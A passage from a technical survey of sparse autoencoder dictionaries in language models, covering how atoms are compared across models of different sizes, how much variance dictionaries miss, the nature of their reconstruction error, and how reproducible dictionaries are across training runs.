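Atoms from models of different sizes are vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare them indirectly, using either the distances among each dictionary's atoms or the tokens on which the atoms are active. They have found a good deal of similarity between models, especially in the middle layers, but two dictionaries can match closely and both be incomplete.

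### Why cosine similarity doesn't work

Cosine similarity requires vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same coordinate system. Separately trained models may use different coordinates even when their widths match. If one model's 768-dimensional space were a random rotation of another's, an atom and its exact counterpart would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, the same as two unrelated atoms.

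One remedy is to learn a map between the spaces. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits affine maps, each a matrix plus an offset, between models of different sizes in the same family. The maps are accurate enough to transfer SAEs from one model to another, and an SAE initialized with transferred weights trains faster than one trained from scratch. Cosine similarities are meaningful again after such a mapping, but errors in the map could make matching dictionaries look different. In a case study on GPT-2, semantic and structural features transferred differently, so a map may work better for some kinds of atom than for others.

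### Measures that don't need matching coordinates

The alternative is to compare patterns that don't depend on the coordinates. Suppose we run the same $n$ tokens through both models, stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's average. Each row of $X$ corresponds to the row of $Y$ from the same token, although the columns don't correspond.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, use this to compare spaces of any width. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, keeps only the directions along which each model's activations vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each space, whose coordinates are most strongly correlated across the tokens, then the next such pair, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

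$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

SVCCA is unaffected by rotation and stretching. It also gives every retained direction equal weight, regardless of how much variance that direction accounts for.

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, gives dominant directions more weight. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

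$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out, not by arbitrary linear maps. Suppose $X$ has two uncorrelated columns of equal size, and $Y$ is the same except that its first column is ten times as large. SVCCA gives a score of 1 if it keeps both directions, while CKA gives $101/(\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{10{,}001})$, or about 0.71.

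Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of rows within each matrix, then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

If the correlation uses ranks, RSA ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023, describe each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for a fixed set of anchor texts:

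$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_m)\big)$$

Every description then has $m$ numbers, whatever the model's width. The description does not depend on rotation or on the activation's length, and it contains almost no information about any part of $x$ that is perpendicular to all the anchors.

One way to compare individual atoms is to correlate their coefficients across tokens. If $f_i(t)$ is the coefficient of atom $i$ on token $t$ in one model, and $g_j(t)$ is the coefficient of atom $j$ in the other, the measure is $\operatorname{corr}_t(f_i(t), g_j(t))$. This measure ignores the atoms' directions, and it requires that the two models split text into the same tokens or that their tokens can be aligned.

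### Width and sample size inflate the scores

Unrelated representations can score well above zero on CKA. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent random activations, the sum of squared entries in the numerator stays positive on average and grows with both widths. When activations vary equally in every direction, their formula implies a chance level of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{n-1+d_X}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{n-1+d_Y}},$$

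where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the widths. For models as wide as GPT-2 small and medium, this gives:

| Tokens compared | Small and small | Small and medium | Medium and medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the similarity expected by chance. Still, with few tokens, two wide models can look more alike than two narrow ones just because they are wider. Using more tokens helps, as does a corrected estimator such as the debiased CKA in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), which can fall below zero.

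Sampling can also push the score down. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily low values for perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that sampling only some neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA. This is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can record every coordinate.

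Correcting similarity scores for chance can itself distort comparisons. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated their scores against shuffled inputs, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this drop can come from calibrating the best score among all pairs of layers. On the LLaMA-1 models, that procedure turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed position, either halfway through or at the end, the calibrated trend with model size kept its direction. They conclude that whether larger models converge in their overall geometry is still an open question. It would be safer to choose the pairs of layers in advance when comparing dictionaries across model sizes.

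### Comparing the atoms of SAEs

The measures above compare activations, but they work equally well on atoms if each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds a matched pair of atoms instead of a token. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a retitled version of the paper that ITDA's authors cite for universality, do this in four steps:

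1. Run the same text through both models and pair each atom in one SAE with the atom in the other whose coefficients correlate with it most strongly.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five top tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several atoms share a partner.
3. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in matching rows and compute SVCCA and RSA.
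4. Repeat the calculation with random pairings to find the chance level.

The comparison covered eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70m (width 512) with Pythia-160m (width 768), and Google's Gemma 2 2B (width 2,304) with Gemma 2 9B (width 3,584). Between layer 11 of the smaller Gemma and layer 21 of the larger one, SVCCA was 0.70 for matched atoms and 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195 for matched atoms and 0.0004 for random pairings. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any layer it was compared with.

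Son, Rathore and colleagues (*Semantic Convergence*, 2025) applied much the same method to the same two Gemma models, which they describe as differing fourfold in size. Their best scores were 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA. SVCCA was around 0.35 in early layers and 0.37 in a late layer of the larger model. Because both studies used the same models, their agreement suggests that the calculations are right but doesn't show that the results extend to other models.

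Both studies test only atoms that already behave alike. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of their pairs, but only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models, where the SVCCA score was 0.3. Many of the discarded atoms were punctuation atoms, so not all of them differ between the models, but the scores provide no evidence that they match.

The high SVCCA scores may also apply to less of each space than they seem to. Lan and colleagues repeated the test on groups of atoms related to a single concept, comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m. The last column is an additional calculation, explained below.

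| Concept | Pairs of atoms | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random | Expected by chance for one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$. The random scores follow this formula almost exactly, which suggests that each score compares roughly one direction per model. If SVCCA had averaged over ten directions, the chance level for 228 pairs would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.05. If each score does compare only one direction, a score of 0.7 means that two models arrange their matched atoms similarly along one leading direction, but it doesn't test the others. This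 could help explain why RSA scores, which use all the coordinates, are so much lower.

Atoms in two dictionaries can be active on the same tokens without being arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues found sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. Son and colleagues found some of the highest activation correlations between early layers and between late ones, where SVCCA was comparatively low. Which layers appear most alike therefore depends on the measure.

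### Do the activations themselves agree?

Differences between dictionaries could come from the SAEs instead of the models, so it helps to compare activations without any dictionary. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, did this for 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found each text's 10 nearest neighbours at every layer, using the activation of the last token. They then measured how many neighbours two layers had in common:

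$$M_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\big|$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts nearest to text $i$ in model $A$. Unrelated layers would on average share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours, about 0.5% in this case, regardless of width.

For one text about ice climbing, Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 and Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 had 7 of the 10 neighbours in common. Many of those texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the shared property may have been superficial. At layer 30 of Llama, all 10 neighbours were different, and 6 of them were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

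Every pair of models showed this pattern, with the most similar layers at corresponding depths. Models of different sizes therefore seem to go through a similar sequence of representations, stretched or compressed to fit their number of layers. This suggests that pools could be compared by pairing layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of GPT-2 medium, which would preserve the order of the layers. The correspondence is only approximate. In the ice-climbing example, the first match paired a layer about 31% of the way through Llama with one about 48% of the way through Gemma.

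### Optimal transport between dictionaries

One dictionary may use two atoms for something another describes with one, and a one-to-one pairing can't represent this. Suvorikova and colleagues solve this with optimal transport, moving weight between atoms to compare two whole dictionaries. Cao and colleagues' method moved weight between tokens to compare two atoms.

Each atom's weight is its share of the dictionary's energy, where an atom's energy is its average squared coefficient. The cost of moving one unit of weight from atom $j$ in one dictionary to atom $k$ in the other is

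$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j g_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g_k^2]}}\right),$$

where $f_j$ and $g_k$ are their coefficients on the same token. The fraction is the atoms' activation similarity. The cost is 0 if their coefficients are always proportional, and 2 if they are never active together. The method looks for the cheapest way to turn one dictionary's weights into the other's, with a small penalty that spreads out the plan and makes it easier to compute. The total cost is the discrepancy between the dictionaries.

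Suppose one dictionary has a single atom for dogs, and the other has one for large dogs and one for small dogs, with 80% and 20% of the single atom's energy. The activation similarities are $\sqrt{0.8}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$, so the costs are 0.21 and 1.11. Moving 80% of the weight to the large-dog atom and 20% to the small-dog atom gives a discrepancy of 0.39. This plan links the single atom to both, whereas a one-to-one method would leave the small-dog atom unmatched.

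Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that activation similarity and cosine similarity can disagree completely, even when the dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose all activations lie along one direction and differ only in strength. A dictionary can have two atoms pointing in that direction, one active when the strength is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2. The atoms have a cosine similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

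For the opposite case, suppose every activation is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions. If each direction has its own atom, the two atoms have equal coefficients on every token. Their activation similarity is 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.

This result is a particular problem for comparisons across sizes, because cosine similarity isn't available there without a learned map. Two atoms in different models can be active on exactly the same tokens while representing different things that happen to occur together. A third measure in the paper could help. It removes each atom's contribution and compares the resulting changes in the model's output. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so in principle these changes are comparable despite the difference in width.

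The experiments compared SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts, not SAEs from models of different sizes. The models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two trained on simple stories, TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M. In TinyStories-1M, for example, two atoms both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, about 99% of the first atom's weight moved to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second atom's weight. The second atom therefore covers almost everything the first does, along with other things.

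In the three larger models, low-energy atoms caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The least energetic atoms, which held only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement, while the most energetic atoms, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. Comparing only the strongest atoms would therefore make these dictionaries look more alike than they are.

### One dictionary for several models

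Researchers can train a single dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models, which all have around a billion parameters but have different widths and tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder and its own direction for every atom. The models share only the numbering of the atoms, so atom 500, for example, should mean the same thing in all of them.

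Ognev and colleagues align the tokenizers by cutting the text at points where all four models have processed the same words. For half of the training, they use all the models jointly to choose the 128 atoms for each stretch of text. For the other half, they use one randomly selected model to choose the atoms for all four, so that each model can work without the others. The training loss also favors codes from one model that can reconstruct another model's activations.

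The shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance on average, only slightly less than the 83.1% explained by SAEs trained separately for each model. When the 128 atoms are selected separately for each model, about 59 are the same in all four for a typical piece of text. New models can also be added to an existing dictionary. Ognev and colleagues left out each model in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and froze it, then fitted only an encoder and decoder for the missing model. This worked about 98% as well as the model's own SAE.

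The researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement is a direct result of the training loss. Agreement about what the atoms do is weaker than agreement about when they are active. Scores for how strongly each atom responds to inputs and influences outputs correlated at only about 0.5 between models. The dictionary also covers just one layer in each model, about 85% of the way through.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) first maps the models' activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and one out of it. The adapters are trained to preserve each model's activations and to give the same text similar positions across models. A single SAE then represents each point in the common space with 32 of its 32,768 atoms.

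For the same text, the sets of active atoms in any two of the five models had an average Jaccard similarity between 0.59 and 0.61. This means about 24 of the 32 atoms were the same, whereas random sets would share almost none. These figures aren't comparable to the similar scores of 0.56 to 0.59 for ITDA pools of the same architecture, because the ITDA scores compare the labels of whole dictionaries instead of the atoms active on one token.

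Kim and colleagues chose the five models by screening candidates with a simple linear map to a reference model. They kept only those for which the map usually picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. Every candidate had a success rate of either at least 90% or at most 5%, so some models evidently don't fit into the common space this easily.

### Why agreement doesn't show coverage

Models' active atoms can overlap even when the common space loses much of one model's information, as OLMo-2-7B shows in Kim and colleagues' study. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the common space can hold. When the model was added after training, translating its activations into the common space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, compared with about 99% for the models used to build the space. But OLMo's active atoms overlapped with those of the other models as much as theirs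 did with one another, with Jaccard similarities of 0.60 to 0.61.

The same can happen with features that neither dictionary contains. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If the samples have $n_1$ and $n_2$ animals and share $s$, the estimate is $n_1 n_2 / s$. A large overlap suggests that the samples include most of the population, but only if animals missing from the first sample are no more likely than others to be missing from the second.

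Dictionaries break this condition because they all tend to miss rare features. Suppose two models each have the same 1,000 common features and 2,000 rare ones, and that each dictionary independently finds a common feature with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.02. On average, each dictionary contains 990 features, and the two share about 903. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.84, and the ecologists' formula gives an estimated total of 1,085 features. The true total is 3,000, so each dictionary covers a third of the features.

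Different SAEs do seem to tend to miss the same features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with features of unequal frequency, all four types of SAE recovered mainly the most common features.

An experiment on pruned models appears to contradict this picture. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after setting some of the models' weights to zero. A pruned model keeps its original coordinates, so they could match atoms by cosine similarity. After zeroing the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B, they found a close match for 76% of the rarest fifth of atoms but only 15% of the most frequent fifth.

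For these comparisons, the SAEs trained before and after pruning seem to have shared a random seed. Rarely active atoms receive few updates during training, so some may have matched simply because they had stayed close to the same starting point. When the seeds differed, fewer than 4% of atoms matched, even between dictionaries trained on the same model. The result also covers only atoms that the dictionaries contain, so it doesn't measure how many rare features both lack.

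Atoms that match well also aren't necessarily the important ones. Borobia and colleagues removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched atoms, one at a time, and the two groups had about the same effect on the model's output on average.

An atom without a match is more useful for finding gaps than one with a match. Suppose a dictionary for GPT-2 medium has an atom for legal citations, and the one for GPT-2 small doesn't. Either the small model doesn't represent legal citations, or its dictionary missed them. Training a linear classifier on the small model's activations would help tell these apart. If the classifier detects legal citations reliably and no atom or small group of atoms does, the dictionary has probably missed something. Repeating this for every unmatched atom would give a list of likely gaps.

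## How much of a single layer does its dictionary leave out?

Recent dictionaries commonly leave about a tenth to a fifth of their own layer's variance unexplained, and many rarer concepts have no atom. Pooling may not fill these gaps, because it helps only if another layer's dictionary contains a suitable atom, and separately trained dictionaries may all miss the same things.

### How much current dictionaries preserve

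How much a dictionary leaves out depends heavily on how many atoms are active per token. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, the freely trained SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B explained 85% of the variance with 160 active atoms per token, close to the 83% average that Ognev and colleagues reported for four other models.

With longer codes, SAEs can preserve almost all of the model's performance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss score of 0.997 for an SAE on the same model. In the earlier example where zeroing the activations raised the loss by 8.0, this score would mean a rise of 0.024. But the SAE had about 1,900 active atoms per token, nearly as many as the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, so its code was hardly sparse. An SAE trained on a hundredth of the data scored 0.995, so a near-perfect score doesn't require much training.

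How much a dictionary leaves out also depends on its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on text from a single domain with the general-purpose SAEs released in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The specialized SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every code length and preserved the model's performance better. This suggests that dictionaries trained on general text leave out a good deal of what the model represents in specialized text.

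### What the error consists of

The unexplained part of the activations is sometimes called the "dark matter" of SAEs. The simplest explanation for it is that the dictionary is missing some atoms. Suppose an activation is 3 units along $d_1$ plus 2 units along a perpendicular direction $d_2$, and the dictionary contains only $d_1$. The error is then $2d_2$, the activation's projection onto $d_2$. Multiplying the activation by the matrix $d_2 d_2^\top$ gives the correct error for any amounts of $d_1$ and $d_2$. If missing atoms were the only problem, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to the rest, a linear map could predict almost all of the error from the activation.

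Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ to 150,000 activations,

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx,$$

and tested it on another 97,000. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers.

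$B$ was capturing more than shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so part of the error points along the activation, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million atoms at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 atoms active at a time. The larger dictionaries had less linear error, as one would expect if they contained more of the missing features, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The middle layer of Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern, while in some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly.

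If this trend continues, adding atoms without lengthening the codes can't eliminate the error. Suppose a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and half of the remaining 20% is nonlinear. Even a much larger dictionary would then explain at most about 90% with codes of the same length. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted levels off before reaching such a limit, so some linear error would remain too. This is an extrapolation, though from dictionary sizes that span a 64-fold range.

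They then checked whether the two kinds of error differ, and the differences were fairly small. New SAEs explained about 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error, and the atoms for the linear error were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both kinds of error also damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

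When Engels and colleagues replaced the single-pass encoder with gradient pursuit to get better codes, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

### Features that are not single directions

Some nonlinear error could come from features that need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Days of the week are a natural example, because Sunday leads back to Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, day $k$ is at

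$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

and moving forward by a day is a rotation of about 51 degrees.

An SAE can describe this circle with seven atoms, one per day, so that each day has an exact code with a single active atom. But these codes don't show how the days are related, and a reader would have to compare the atoms' directions to find their order.

Four atoms, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, would also be enough. The code for day 1 would then be 0.62 of one atom and 0.78 of another, and neither atom would stand for a particular day. The sparsity penalty is lower for the seven-atom version because its codes are shorter. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly, but neither has an atom that represents the cycle itself.

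A continuous cycle, such as the time of day, is harder to represent. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms and one active at a time, the worst-case error is a fraction $\sin^2(\pi/N)$ of the activation's squared length. This is 19% for 7 atoms, 1.7% for 24 and 0.1% for 100. A dictionary may therefore use dozens of atoms for a feature that occupies only two dimensions. Allowing two neighbouring atoms to be active would remove the error but make the codes longer.

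The error from this kind of approximation is almost entirely nonlinear. With seven atoms, the error averages about 6% of the squared length, and the best linear map can predict only about 6% of that error. Circles and other curved arrangements are therefore plausible sources of the nonlinear error in real SAEs, although Engels and colleagues did not measure how much of it these shapes cause.

### Which known concepts have an atom?

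In an early check of coverage in 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, but even the dictionary of 34 million atoms had atoms for only about 60% of them. They also found that how often a concept occurs is a good predictor of whether it has an atom.

The missing boroughs are probably gaps in the dictionary, but the model might instead represent a borough as a combination of more general features, such as "London" and "north-east", or represent it mainly at a layer other than the middle one.

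Synthetic data avoids this uncertainty. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if its more general parent, "dog", is too. The SAEs have 4,096 atoms, so at most a quarter of the features can have their own atom. This is deliberate, because *SynthSAEBench* expects dictionaries for real models to be too small as well.

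The main test uses the F1 score to measure how well each atom detects its closest feature. F1 combines precision (the share of an atom's activity that coincides with the feature) and recall (the share of the feature's activity that the atom picks up). A perfect detector scores 1, and the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained nearly all the information the SAEs missed. Longer codes improved recall but reduced precision.

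An SAE with an F1 score of 0.88 may not cover 88% of the features it has room for, because several atoms can detect the same feature and all score well while other features go undetected. Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so circular features can't explain the shortfall.

SAEs that used matching pursuit explained the most variance in this benchmark but recovered features poorly. When the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features less well. ITDA also uses matching pursuit, although it collects its atoms instead of training them. Good reconstruction by an ITDA dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that it had found the model's features.

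Larger dictionaries don't always help isolate specific knowledge. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught several models facts about invented authors, then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 atoms at every layer. They used Jaccard similarity to compare the atoms active on questions about one author with those active on questions about the others. In GPT-2 medium, the overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.81 as the dictionaries grew. In GPT-2 small, it stayed at about 0.96. All the SAEs used ReLU, so a newer design might separate the invented authors better.

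### Interpretable atoms from a random model

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its atoms have clear meanings. In automated tests, a language model describes an atom from examples, then uses the description to predict where else the atom is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether a dictionary can score high on such a test even when the model it was built from has learned nothing.

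In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters had similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights, and explained similar amounts of variance. The scores were closest in the larger models. In a control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the interpretability scores dropped to near chance.

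The control suggests why random models do so well. A random model still gives each token a consistent starting vector, so its activations contain information about which words are present. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i f_i d_i = \sum_i f_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is a sum of the same length with new directions. Real layers aren't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks can preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it. An atom that responds to one word is also easy to describe.

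Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, atoms mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its current title is more cautious. It claims only that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

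The partly random SAE of Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, is a more recent baseline, and a stronger one because it keeps the trained model. It nearly matched an ordinary SAE on three further tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each test five times on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and calculated how large a difference must be to exceed the tests' noise.

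| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Detecting a concept with one atom | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

The interpretability difference is probably real but small. The difference in detecting concepts is within the noise, and on the third test the partly random SAE did slightly better. Chanin's thresholds account only for noise in the tests, so differences between training runs add uncertainty.

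Completely fixed random atoms did noticeably worse at changing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions matters for that task. But the random atoms could match an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts. With tens of thousands of atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

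Chanin also found that scores on two other SAEBench tests can fall as an SAE trains longer. One of them is the concept-removal test on which averaged ensembles did badly in Gadgil and colleagues' study, which weakens that result as evidence against pooling.

### Could another layer's dictionary fill the gap?

A pool might contain a concept that one layer's dictionary lacks because each added dictionary is another chance to include that concept. Suppose each of 12 dictionaries has a 10% chance of containing an atom for a rare concept. If the chances are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one dictionary contains it. If the dictionaries all miss the same concepts, the chance remains 10%.

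Two things suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. How often a concept appears in the text strongly affects whether it gets an atom, and that frequency is the same at every layer. Different dictionaries for a single layer also reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small SAE's errors by a constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. They did not make this comparison across layers, where a concept might be more prominent at one depth than another.

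One experiment tested whether earlier dictionaries could account for the layer 20 dictionary's error in Gemma 2 9B. It fitted a separate linear map to that error from the SAE reconstruction of each of the three terms that add up to the layer 20 activation (the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output). Each map explained only 6–10% of the error. If the layer 20 dictionary explained 80% of the variance, recovering a tenth of its error would raise this to 82%.

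This is the most direct evidence available, but it isn't quite a test of pooling. The fitted maps could rotate and rescale the earlier reconstructions, which a plain pool can't do. But a pool could include atoms from more distant layers, and one could choose whichever of all its atoms best fit the layer 20 activation. Engels and colleagues also report each component separately, so the three combined might explain more than any one alone.

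When McDougall and colleagues built joint dictionaries for Gemma 3, they first tried to start training from atoms selected from each single-layer dictionary, but many atoms from different layers represented roughly the same concept. So they went through the layers in order and, for each atom they selected, excluded the most similar atoms in later layers. This gave much better overall coverage.

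## Would a second training run find the same dictionary?

A second training run would find only part of the same dictionary. When researchers retrain an SAE, changing only its random starting weights, most of the common atoms reappear but many of the rare ones don't. The share that reappears ranges from about 30% to more than 90%, depending on the model and the SAE's size and type.

If a layer has a definite list of features, a complete dictionary contains all of it, so any two complete dictionaries share at least that list. If two dictionaries share only 42% of their atoms, either the list fits inside that 42% and the other atoms are surplus, or at least one dictionary is incomplete. The layer may also have no definite list, because several sets of directions describe it equally well. Then it isn't clear what "complete" could mean beyond good reconstruction.

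### Same data, different atoms

The 42% figure comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the atoms one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

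Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their atoms.

Some of the unshared atoms are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated interpretability test. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the two had an average similarity of 0.10. Shared atoms were easier to interpret on average, but a single run evidently misses some things that a person would recognize as features.

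Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap rose with longer training and fell with longer codes and larger dictionaries. The effect of size makes it less likely that scaling up will produce the full list. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same code length. The researchers conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not exhaustively list what the model uses.

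### Splitting, absorption and atoms made of atoms

Changing the dictionary size also changes the atoms. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad atom with several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues cite an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. It isn't obvious which dictionary has the right units.

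Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" atom also includes the L direction, the code for "lion" needs one atom instead of two. The L atom then stays inactive on "lion", and anyone using it to detect words that start with L will find unexplained gaps. Absorption probably isn't the main reason runs differ. As Paulo and Belrose point out, shorter codes and longer training make absorption worse, but both increased the overlap between runs.

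In their work on canonical units, Leask and colleagues tested whether atoms break down into simpler parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-atoms and used about four to rebuild each atom. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

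The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector with 768 numbers. To test whether the breakdowns were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms and asked it to pick that atom from five options. It picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

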